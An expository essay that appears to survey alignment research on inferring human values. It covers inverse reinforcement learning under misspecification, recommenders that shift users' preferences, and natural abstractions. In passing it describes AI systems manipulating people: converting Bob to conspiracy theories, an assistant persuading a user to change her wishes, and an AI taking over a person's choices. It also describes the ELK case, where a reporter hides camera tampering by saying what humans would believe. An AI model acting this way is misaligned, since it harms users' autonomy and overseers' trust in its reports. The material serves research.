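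Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure closeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions are typically about 0.5 apart. The paper proves the following for the usual models of rational and noisily rational behaviour:

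| What the observer gets wrong | What it can still guarantee |
|---|---|
| β, the reliability of a noisily rational person's choices | The correct ranking of policies |
| How much the person discounts later rewards, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The chances that an action leads to each outcome, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |

Getting β wrong is harmless, as in the tea and coffee example, where a different β changed how much better tea was but never put coffee ahead. But if the person's behaviour departs slightly from the noisily rational model, there may be no useful guarantee that the inferred ranking is accurate, since it can be almost the reverse of the true one.

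*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the observer's model is right, the behaviour of a noisily rational agent leaves open how its reward is spread over time. The observer can raise the reward for one step and lower the reward for the next to compensate, without changing the predicted behaviour. This ambiguity helps explain why discounting matters so much.

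Suppose that going to bed is worth 0 to Mara and that the observer thinks she values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. Here are two accounts of watching another episode:

- It is worth +1 tonight and −2 tomorrow, for a total of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8.
- It is worth +91 tonight and −102 tomorrow, for a total of 91 − 0.9 × 102 = −0.8.

Both accounts explain equally well why she goes to bed. But if her actual discount factor is 0.89, the totals become −0.78 and +0.22, so watching is now the better choice under the account with the large numbers. An error of 0.01 was enough to reverse the result, and with larger numbers an even smaller error would be enough.

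These are worst cases. It is hard to believe that one episode is worth 91 points tonight and minus 102 in the morning, and an observer could exclude such functions by limiting the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates in ways like this may avoid part of the problem, provided that the true reward function remains among them. In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, better models of people's biases reduced the errors in the inferred rewards, which also gives some grounds for optimism. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will produce a fully accurate model of human choice outside very narrow domains, because it would have to answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

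People who want to check a controller from the outside face a related limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI is competent, that it makes the best decisions by its own beliefs, and that the observer can see how well it does. Even then, its behaviour in one setting only partly determines what it will do in another. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models explain everything it has done so far, but would lead it to choose opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt also prove that observers cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful the AI believes its own decisions to be.

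### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these results treat the person's policy as fixed, but people also learn what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees only what the viewer picks, while the viewer also experiences how good each pick was. What the observer can infer about the viewer's preferences therefore depends on how the viewer learns from those experiences.

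Suppose first that the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average reward she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find out what she likes best simply by guessing that she most wants whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the viewer's own loss from learning.

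But the observer may never find out how much she values the other options. Suppose she picks thrillers over comedies every time. Both may be worth 0.5 to her, or thrillers may be worth 1 and comedies 0. She is a no-regret learner in both cases and makes the same choices. The observer's safest guess for comedies is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way, and watching her for longer won't improve it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every method faces this problem with some no-regret learner.

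This is a serious gap for a controller that is supposed to limit itself. Applying a rule against leaving Mara worse off requires information about how bad the other options are for her, and her favourite alone doesn't provide it. If the service runs out of thrillers, it has to work out whether she would rather watch a comedy or nothing.

The observer can do better if the viewer is noisily rational and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. Because she still occasionally chooses worse options, the observer can infer how much she likes them from how often she picks them, as in the tea and coffee example. If her estimates improve fast enough, the observer's total error over T choices grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer must know β, and can recover only the differences between the options' rewards, since adding the same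 amount to every reward would not change her choices. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that similar guarantees hold when error is measured by comparing the choices that the true and inferred rewards would produce.

Both kinds of learner move towards what they want. If Mara can't resist cliffhangers and that never changes, she is neither kind of learner, so neither guarantee applies to her.

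### Looking at how a choice comes about

Theorem 1 concerns what a person does in each situation and ignores the process inside her that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the process can contain information that the behaviour does not. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can either fold or call, which leads to a comparison of hands, and she decides to call.

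Alice may be calling because she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a lot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is rational under both.

If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could tell whether she was trying to win or lose. Either of two procedures would lead her to call here. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

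The paper cautions that reading the procedure works only if the labels on its parts are accurate, and a human brain has no labels. In ordinary life, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her behavior already relies on many normative assumptions.

A controller could apply the same idea to Mara by lengthening the pause before the next episode from five seconds to a minute. If she often goes to bed during the longer pause, she was probably watching on impulse before, but if she waits and watches anyway, she had probably decided to. The controller would then know more about how she chooses, but it would still need a normative assumption to conclude that an impulse counts for less than a decision. That assumption is much easier to state and defend once the controller can distinguish the two.

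### What human text adds

People often write about what others want and the mistakes they make, in novels, advice columns, reviews and messages to friends. A controller built on a language model has learned to predict such text. It can better predict how a friend would respond to Mara's story about the missed train if it represents the judgement that she wanted sleep and gave in to the cliffhanger. The controller can therefore learn about the normative assumptions people share without deriving them from Mara's choices.

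Theorem 1 still holds, because writing is behaviour too. A controller could predict every judgement in the text and treat it as a fact about what people write, with no bearing on what Mara values. Someone has to decide that these judgements count as evidence of her values. But the builders can make that single decision openly, and it could replace many separate assumptions about how strong each bias is.

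The judgements in text are imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people overlook their own biases and that changing the order of questions can affect how they describe their own values. A controller that learned from text would inherit these inconsistencies and the disagreements between cultures. Still, premise 2 is much more plausible for such a controller than for a recommender trained only on clicks, whose data would show that Mara watched the next episode but not what she told her friends in the morning.

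## Which preferences count when the system can change them

Even if a controller knows exactly what Mara wants today, its actions can change what she wants tomorrow. If she would rather sleep than keep watching a show, a week of trailers may lead her to ask for the next episode instead. She would then give a different answer than before about whether the trailers left her worse off.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem, the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a variable θ, which stands for everything in a person that affects how she evaluates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. This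 changes the model in two ways:

- Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score differently depending on the person's state of mind.
- The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, moves the world to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

The model doesn't specify which R_θ should score an action. Designers have to choose, and their choice determines which kinds of influence increase the system's reward.

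### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Bob scores the AI's actions differently in each state.

| Bob's state | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

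A recommender that maximises engagement over time in effect scores each action by the preferences Bob has when it happens. Bob starts out ordinary, so the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure totals 100H − 200 and doing nothing totals 10H. The AI therefore leaves Bob alone if there are two steps, when the totals are 0 and 20, but converts him if there are three, when they are 100 and 30.

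The result depends on which of Bob's preferences do the scoring, as the totals for three steps show.

| Preferences that score every step | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the time | 30 | 100 |
| Those he starts with | 30 | −300 |
| Those he ends with | 30 | 300 |

Scoring by final preferences is the most permissive. The AI converts Bob even with only one step, because the converted Bob scores the earlier exposure +100. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes an everyday version, in which an assistant can't get a table at a full restaurant, so it persuades the user that she wants to eat somewhere else and earns a thumbs up.

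Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he is still ordinary when the AI learns what he wants. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, three exposures score +300, so the AI keeps him that way and would reverse any change of mind.

The claim that Bob is better off after his conversion, which would support accepting the engagement-style result, assumes that his new 100 per step and his earlier 10 are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two Bobs could also compete through their scores. If ordinary Bob knew how the AI would use his answers, he could rate exposure low enough to block his conversion. The converted Bob could then raise his own rating to outweigh it, and neither would have a reason to stop.

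The same table of scores fits Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges while she is tired and wants them once she has energy. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the states, probabilities and scores can forbid one and allow the other.

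Even a designer who knows every reward function a person could have, and how each action would change which one they have, can't work out from that knowledge what the AI should do. This problem is different from the gap Armstrong and Mindermann found between how people behave and what they want.

### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing whose preferences count. Two more of their examples show why some of the gentler rules fail. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant motivated him to become one, he would dislike the life, scoring it at −10 per step. In the other, users enjoy clickbait at first but then lose trust in the recommendations.

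| Rule | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Score by the preferences of the moment | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Score by final preferences | Converts Bob, given one step |
| Score by initial preferences | Makes Derek a poet and keeps him one; can lock Bob in |
| Score by the preferences people would have had without the system | Also makes Derek a poet, and serves clickbait |
| Score by the preferences of the moment, but leave their natural course unchanged | In most of the examples, allows only inaction |
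| Score by the preferences of the moment, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Score by one set of preferences that the designers trust | Designers have to know which set to trust |
| Act only in ways that every set of preferences rates at least as good as inaction, and choose an efficient option among these | Leaves both Bob and Diana alone |

Each rule either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The examples are small and their scores are invented, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The last rule guarantees that no version of the person would have preferred the system to do nothing. It permits influence that all the versions welcome, but one version's objections can stop the system from doing anything.

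Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait brings immediate reward but erodes trust later, so a longer horizon can remove the incentive to serve it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon creates an incentive to convert people to new preferences when doing so lowers reward at first and raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person whose preferences can change only once, and permanently. If her average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then scoring by current preferences makes influence optimal over a long enough horizon. They also construct a case where influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

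### Manipulation as override

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann instead fix one reward function for the person and ask whether the AI has led her to act against it. They say an AI *overrides* a person's reward function R when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret for R. Regret is the difference between the reward she gets under R and the reward she would have got if the AI had taken the best action open to it.

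Suppose the best year Mara could have is worth 10 to her. If left alone, she loses some sleep to cliffhangers and has a year worth 6. If the service persuades her to organise her evenings around its programmes, her year is worth 2, even if she watches eagerly. The regret is 8, so the persuasion counts as an override.

Applying the definition still requires a normative assumption. The service may have disabled Mara's planner while her reward function stayed the same, or she may be perfectly rational and now want to watch television. The persuasion is an override only under the first account.

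The definition also has no natural zero. If the service could have helped Mara choose perfectly but left her alone instead, her regret is 4. By this standard, failing to make someone perfectly rational is also an override and differs from manipulation only in degree.

Worse, an AI that sincerely serves R may gain by taking control. If it can replace Mara's flawed policy with one that maximises R, her year rises from 6 to 10 and the regret falls to zero. Under the definition, the takeover would then be the only action that does not override her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. A controller whose concept of value included R but none of these ideas would have no reason to let Mara run her own life.

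Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe from this. Suppose Mara's year is already worth 10, and the AI gives a 1% probability to the theory that whatever she ends up pursuing is what she truly wants. The AI could give her an easily satisfied desire, which would raise her year to 100 under that theory but lower it to 9.5 under her original reward function. The expected score would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from leaving her unchanged.

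Measuring from the year Mara would have had without the service solves only part of the problem. Leaving her alone would then count as zero and the persuasion as a loss of 4, which matches ordinary judgement better. But the takeover would still count as a gain of 4.

### When a controller has to know what people would want without it

The "without the service" baseline matters especially for controllers, because planning influence can require one. The effect of a sales call is the difference between what a customer does after the call and what she would have done anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated sales agent has time for one call:

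| Customer | Chance of buying without a call | Chance of buying after a call |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An agent with only the right-hand column would call Mara and gain 0.05 sales on average, whereas calling Tom would gain 0.30. When influence is scarce or uses up resources, a controller does better if it can identify who would have taken the desired action without persuasion.

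The controller's task gives it a reason to learn what Mara would want in its absence, which lends the hopeful argument some support. If the controller already represents those preferences, its builders might use that representation to restrain it. They can't count on the task giving it a similar reason to learn what Mara regrets.

But the controller may not need to know what each customer would be like without its influence. The agent can choose correctly if it stores only the two differences, 0.05 and 0.30, without knowing either customer's starting point. A service that can send everyone unlimited free trailers doesn't need even those differences, as long as it knows that trailers never reduce viewing. And a controller trained by trial and error could learn, without predicting what Bob would otherwise be like, that exposing him works better than leaving him alone.

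A controller has more need to model what people are like without its influence when that influence wears off. Bob returns to his ordinary state as soon as the AI stops, so an AI that plans with a model of him has to include that state and how he returns to it. The same is true of a salesperson who expects buyers to have second thoughts, or a campaign that has to keep its converts until polling day. Controllers that pursue many aims over long periods therefore have the most reason to represent people as they would be without interference.

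Even then, the baseline describes preferences rather than values. Without the service, Mara might still stay up too late reading a novel that ends every chapter on a cliffhanger. A controller can predict this perfectly without representing her wish to be in bed.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a model of users can supply such a baseline. They simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to what a recommender showed them, then trained a neural network on records of what each user had seen and chosen. Given a user's history, the network estimated her current preferences. To predict how these would change under a different recommender, the researchers ran the model forward one step at a time:

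1. Estimate the user's next preferences from her history.
2. Let the new recommender choose what to show her.
3. Simulate her choice and add it to the history.
4. Repeat.

A recommender that shows items at random stood in for having no recommender, and the resulting drift in users' preferences was called *natural preference shifts*. Although the network had no training data from this recommender, its predictions for a population of users resembled the true drift. So a model trained only to predict choices under some forms of influence could also roughly predict what users would want under a more neutral one.

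The researchers then kept the reward for engagement under users' actual preferences and added a reward for choosing items that would appeal to users under their initial preferences and their natural ones. If trailers have raised Mara's interest in a series from 2 to 8, the service gets credit for the 8, but her original 2 also counts toward its score. In the simulation, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so shifting users toward those tastes increased engagement. Recommenders with full access to the simulated users scored as follows.

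| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement, but only after changing its users' tastes. With the penalties, engagement fell by about 30% and users stayed much closer to both baselines. The penalised recommender's lead in the last column is partly built in, since the researchers trained it on that sum. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, and real services may give recommenders less incentive to do so.

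Real designers would have to train and check the recommender using the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model was least accurate about the unpenalised recommender, which changed people most. It estimated that recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, while its estimate for the penalised one was close.

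The method also assumes a formula for how users choose, a version of the noisy-rationality rule, so a viewer who can't resist cliffhangers would appear to value them in the natural baseline as well. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong formula, but nobody can check inferred preferences against the true ones in real data.

### Removing the reward for influence

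In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the system's incentive to change people instead of penalizing it for changing them. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. The system still gets credit for its other effects, but not for results it achieves through the delicate part.

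The paper's example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific objective scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. In Bob's case, with doing nothing as the default, the objective scores every action as if he were still in his ordinary state, where every exposure scores −100.

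This is narrower than concern for the person. If someone falls into the river for another reason, the agent still takes the short path and collects its 10, because its objective doesn't include the person's welfare. The agent has no incentive to use people as a means, but it can still harm them as a side effect. The approach is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it.

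Users' tastes may not be stable. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. A recommender with no incentive to shape users' tastes would still change them by making good recommendations.

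Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Experiments alone can't identify them beyond a single step, because Mara would have to respond to what the service has shown her with the preferences she would have developed if it had shown her something else. Designers have to calculate the effects from a model of people and further assumptions about how those people would have changed. A more capable controller might supply a better model, but the designers would then depend on the controller for the predictions meant to restrain it.

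### Whether "without influence" means anything definite

Each of these methods needs someone to decide what counts as no influence. For Mara, it might mean a service that picks films at random, a rival service, no television, or her tastes on the day she signed up. She might want something different on a Friday night in each case. Farquhar and colleagues treat this default as a design choice, and their three versions use different defaults. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

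*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often form preferences in the course of choosing, acting and answering questions. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. If so, asking people what they want also influences them, and there may be no fact about what Mara would want without any influence for an AI to discover by modelling her.

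The objection is much weaker against narrow comparisons. The question of what Mara would choose tonight if the service had not sent her a trailer is reasonably clear, and a company can answer it for viewers on average by withholding the trailer from a random half of them. Broader comparisons are less clear. Viewers who get no trailers for a year still have friends who do, and someone who has used the service since childhood has no earlier tastes to return to. A baseline could help a controller avoid particular acts of persuasion, but it is a poor guide to how someone's character should develop over decades.

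A clear baseline would still not show which changes to prevent, because a good tutor or therapist also leaves people wanting things they would not otherwise have wanted. Values, as defined earlier, are what someone would endorse on informed reflection and free of manipulation, so some influences are ruled out and others are desirable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that idealised preferences of this kind always rely on judgements from outside the preferences themselves, such as what counts as full information. Deciding what counts as manipulation also requires an outside judgement. A controller's model may predict how Mara would turn out with the trailers, with a tutor or with neither, but the controller needs a further standard to determine which changes she could reasonably complain about.

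## Whether human values would form a compact concept that can be located

Even a controller whose predictions draw on what people value might store that information in a form nobody could use. Premise 3 is that the information forms a compact concept that builders could find inside the system and connect to a decision rule. The molecule-by-molecule simulation of Mara doesn't satisfy this premise, because it contains her values but has no variable for them. To use those values, builders would also need what *Alignment By Default* calls the *embedding* of values, a specification of which patterns among the molecules correspond to them.

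A simulated forest likewise has no variable for "tree", but trained image networks often have one. Wentworth attributes the difference to capacity. The simulation has enough capacity to track every molecule, while a real network has to use summaries, and "tree" is a very good summary of a great many cells.

### Why different learners might form the same concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalises from trees. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, Wentworth divides it into three claims:

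- Many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions if evolution or training shapes them in our world.
- These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
- They come mostly from information that matters at a distance.

The distance can be in space, in time or along some other chain of causes. The position of one leaf affects the air around it, but the wind soon makes the effect undetectable. Knowing the tree's species is still useful across the valley, because it helps us predict what other trees of that species look like.

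Wentworth's *telephone theorem* describes what information survives a long chain of steps. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each person flips it 1% of the time. After 100 people, the message is right about 57% of the time, and after 500 it is hardly better than a coin toss. In any chain where each stage depends only on the one before, information about the starting point can never increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever remains then passes from stage to stage with almost no loss, and a system that predicts distant things can ignore everything else.

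Children's learning supports the claim that minds converge. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 pixels, and a rule for recognising apples has to classify each one as an apple or not. A child who began with no idea which rules were likelier would need the answers for all 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, about 10³⁰, to single out the right rule. Children need only one or two examples, so they must already see apples as a kind of thing before they hear the word. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) adds that neural networks appear to represent many human concepts, and that engineers can often merge networks, which suggests that their internal representations are similar.

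### From "tree" to "human values"

Wentworth argues that "human", like "tree", is a natural abstraction because studying one example reveals a lot about others elsewhere. Each concept contains information that can be divided into parts, such as the branching patterns of trees or the values of humans.

One objection is that human values are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, so we shouldn't expect them to have a simple form. Wentworth replies that the inside of a tree is a jumble too, yet "tree" is a useful concept. This shows that a messy thing can have a simple summary, but that summary can leave out what matters most. A forester loses little by ignoring the pattern of the bark, while a controller that summarised Mara as someone who likes drama and hates being cheated might miss the harm she would mind most.

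Wentworth's estimates, including the 70% for a simple embedding of human values, date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. His overall estimate was about 10% for the short term and perhaps half that for the long term.

He later said the 70% was his estimate for a narrower claim, that the hypothesis is true and that the *things people care about* are natural abstractions. He raised that estimate to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

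A controller could have clear concepts of sleep, friendship and work without any concept of how much each matters to Mara. Its builders could then forbid it from cutting her sleep below seven hours, but they couldn't tell it to avoid leaving her worse off.

Some things people care about may also be hard for an AI to represent. *Convergence of abstractions* points out that people tend to share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given situation. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that love and laughter may be complicated concepts for a mind without the brain circuits behind them, and that kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem to us. An AI might learn a collection of cues that matched helpfulness in training but not elsewhere. Training on human text reduces this risk, but the AI might still do most of its reasoning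 with concepts other than ours.

Values may also be more compact than a list of everything a person wants. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023) that human values have a structure that lets an AI predict many of them from a limited sample. If Mara wants sleep because she wants to be patient with her children, a system that knows this can infer she would also welcome a quieter street and a shorter commute. The system would need to store only the more basic wants and how the others follow from them.

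### Matching Mara's picture of the world

Before a system can represent how much a person values something, it has to represent the thing itself. *The Pointers Problem* explains why this is difficult even when the person is perfectly rational. People's values concern the real state of the world, described in the terms of their own picture of it. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. But they don't value their friends as arrangements of quantum fields, since people cared about their friends long before anyone had heard of physics. Parts of a person's picture may also correspond to nothing real, so that an AI has nothing to improve, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts.

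Suppose Mara posts film reviews on the video service's forum and values having readers. The service could give her a hundred bots that praise every review, and she would feel just as widely read. To recognize the problem, the service would have to match her concept of a reader to something in its own records, such as accounts with a person behind them. That match is fairly easy, but it is harder to say whether she would count a subscriber who reads only an AI's summary of her reviews, and she may never have thought about it.

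Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place out of view, so she ranks it as highly as a peaceful world. She ranks worlds low when the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, so the AI could conclude that she objects to the news coverage. Ranking the AI's actions instead would require her to foresee their effects, and some actions might not fit her understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval farmer's. Watching her behaviour won't reveal how much she cares about strangers whose lives her choices never affect.

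An AI that adopted Mara's picture of the world would inherit her mistakes, but if it used only its own picture, that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to the things she values. This dilemma is milder if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, because the two pictures will then share most of their concepts. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that the hypothesis gives a reason to expect the concepts to match, which wouldn't follow from Mara's rationality alone.

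### What a controller would abstract

The argument from "tree" to "human values" assumes a learner that has to predict the world in general. An AI that models people to control them needs the information that affects its own results, and much of what influences people's behavior is correlated with their values but distinct from them.

| What the controller tracks | What it helps predict | How it can differ from Mara's values |
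|---|---|---|
| Approval | Ratings and complaints | She may approve of something because she misunderstands it |
| Fear | What she will do to avoid a loss | A false warning works as well as a true one |
| Habit | What she will do on an ordinary evening | It can outlast her reasons for it |
| Trust | Which claims she will act on | She may trust a service that exploits her |

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that an agent trying to affect distant things will care about natural abstractions, because only the information in them reaches that far. This gives a controller with long-range aims a reason to represent whatever is stable in people, such as considered commitments, which can shape someone's choices for decades after the effects of a passing mood have faded.

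Compulsions can also last for decades. A woman might have smoked for twenty years and wanted to stop for nineteen of them. Her craving and her wish to quit are both stable, and both help predict what she does. A controller that only sells cigarettes could merge them into a single number for how likely she is to buy a packet this week. A system that also has to predict whether she will try nicotine patches, or what she will tell her daughter about smoking, has to represent them separately. A controller with broad aims is therefore more likely to have a separate representation of what she would endorse. But it would also have one of her craving, and the prediction task doesn't mark either one as her values.

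### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

Builders could train a small component to find the right representation in the controller and read it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, shows how this can go wrong even for plain facts. It describes an AI that predicts what security cameras will show if it carries out a plan. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The predictor's internal state includes information about the tampering, and the builders want a second component, the reporter, to reveal it.

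The builders train the reporter on situations they understand, where they can supply correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two things the reporter might learn to be. A *direct translator* reports what the AI internally represents as true. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence she has. Both give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when tampering is well hidden, which is when the builders need the reporter.

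Training may even favour the human simulator. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot that learns from human ratings. Checking its answers against its own beliefs helps it avoid statements that users recognise as false. Checking them against the user's beliefs is about as simple and predicts the ratings better, because users sometimes reward falsehoods they believe and punish truths they don't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem in causal diagrams and likewise describes giving answers that people would judge true as a natural thing for an AI to learn instead of honesty.

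ARC's *ELK prize results* explains why rewarding reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state would not rule out human simulators. A human simulator could ignore most of that state, but it could also use it as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the camera footage, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary with the state without revealing what the state represents.

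A controller has a particular reason to represent what people believe, because people act on their beliefs. If the service filled Mara's forum with bots, it would gain from tracking both her belief that she had readers and the fact that she had none, which would help it predict when she might find out. A skilled deceiver is therefore likely to represent the truth somewhere inside it, but it is difficult for the builders to train a reporter that picks it out.

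The same difficulty arises with values, with approval in place of belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builders have 1,000 evenings labelled good or bad for Mara, and that her approval at the time matches her values on 950 of them. The labels could come from her rating that night or from her verdict a week later. On the 50 evenings when her approval and her values differ, the later verdict matches her values 30 times and her earlier approval 20 times.

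| Concept the reporter might use | Agrees with ratings on the night | Agrees with verdicts a week later |
|---|---|---|
| What Mara approves of at the time | 1,000 | 970 |
| What Mara values | 950 | 980 |
| What Mara will say a week later | 970 | 1,000 |

Better labels make Mara's values a better predictor than her momentary approval, but the best fit is always whatever predicts the labels themselves. Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* therefore depends on noise in the labels. If Mara's 20 lapses a week later follow no pattern, no reporter can predict them, and one that tracks her values predicts her labels as well as any can. If she always forgives the series when she watched it on a weekend, a reporter can learn that pattern and predict her labels better than it would by tracking her values. The data must be good enough to point to values, yet noisy enough that a model can't learn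 how people produced the labels. Wentworth says such data may not exist, which helps explain why he gave further training only a 10 to 20% chance of latching on to values.

### What the theorems guarantee

In 2023, critics pointed out that the mathematics behind the natural abstraction hypothesis supported much less than the hypothesis claimed. The telephone theorem describes what information survives over an unlimited distance, whereas useful concepts work over limited ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside the machine but not to someone in another galaxy. No theorem showed that the surviving information would be small enough to count as a compact summary. Several other claims had only sketched proofs, and no one had run major experiments. The critics still thought that examples and intuition substantially supported many of the main claims. Wentworth accepted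 much of the criticism, including that he had overstated one result.

*Natural Latents* fills some of these gaps. Suppose that Mara's sister and the video service predict her viewing equally well but think about her in different terms. Let X₁ be her viewing in spring and X₂ her viewing in autumn. A *latent* is an unobserved quantity Λ that someone uses to explain the data, such as the sister's idea of how strongly cliffhangers affect Mara. It is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

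- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, the spring tells us nothing more about the autumn.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures remaining uncertainty. Either season alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine it, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common.

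Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the sister's latent is natural, then any latent the service uses to explain the connection between the seasons must determine hers, because anything that can be learned from either season alone must be part of what connects them. They also prove that, among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. The service might use the entire spring record as its latent, which trivially satisfies mediation, so the guarantee holds only if the sister's latent can be recovered from the spring record alone. The same argument applies to the autumn.

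The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and we want to know whether heads or tails came up more often in the first round. Seeing only the second round leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the answer, where 1 bit would be complete ignorance. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

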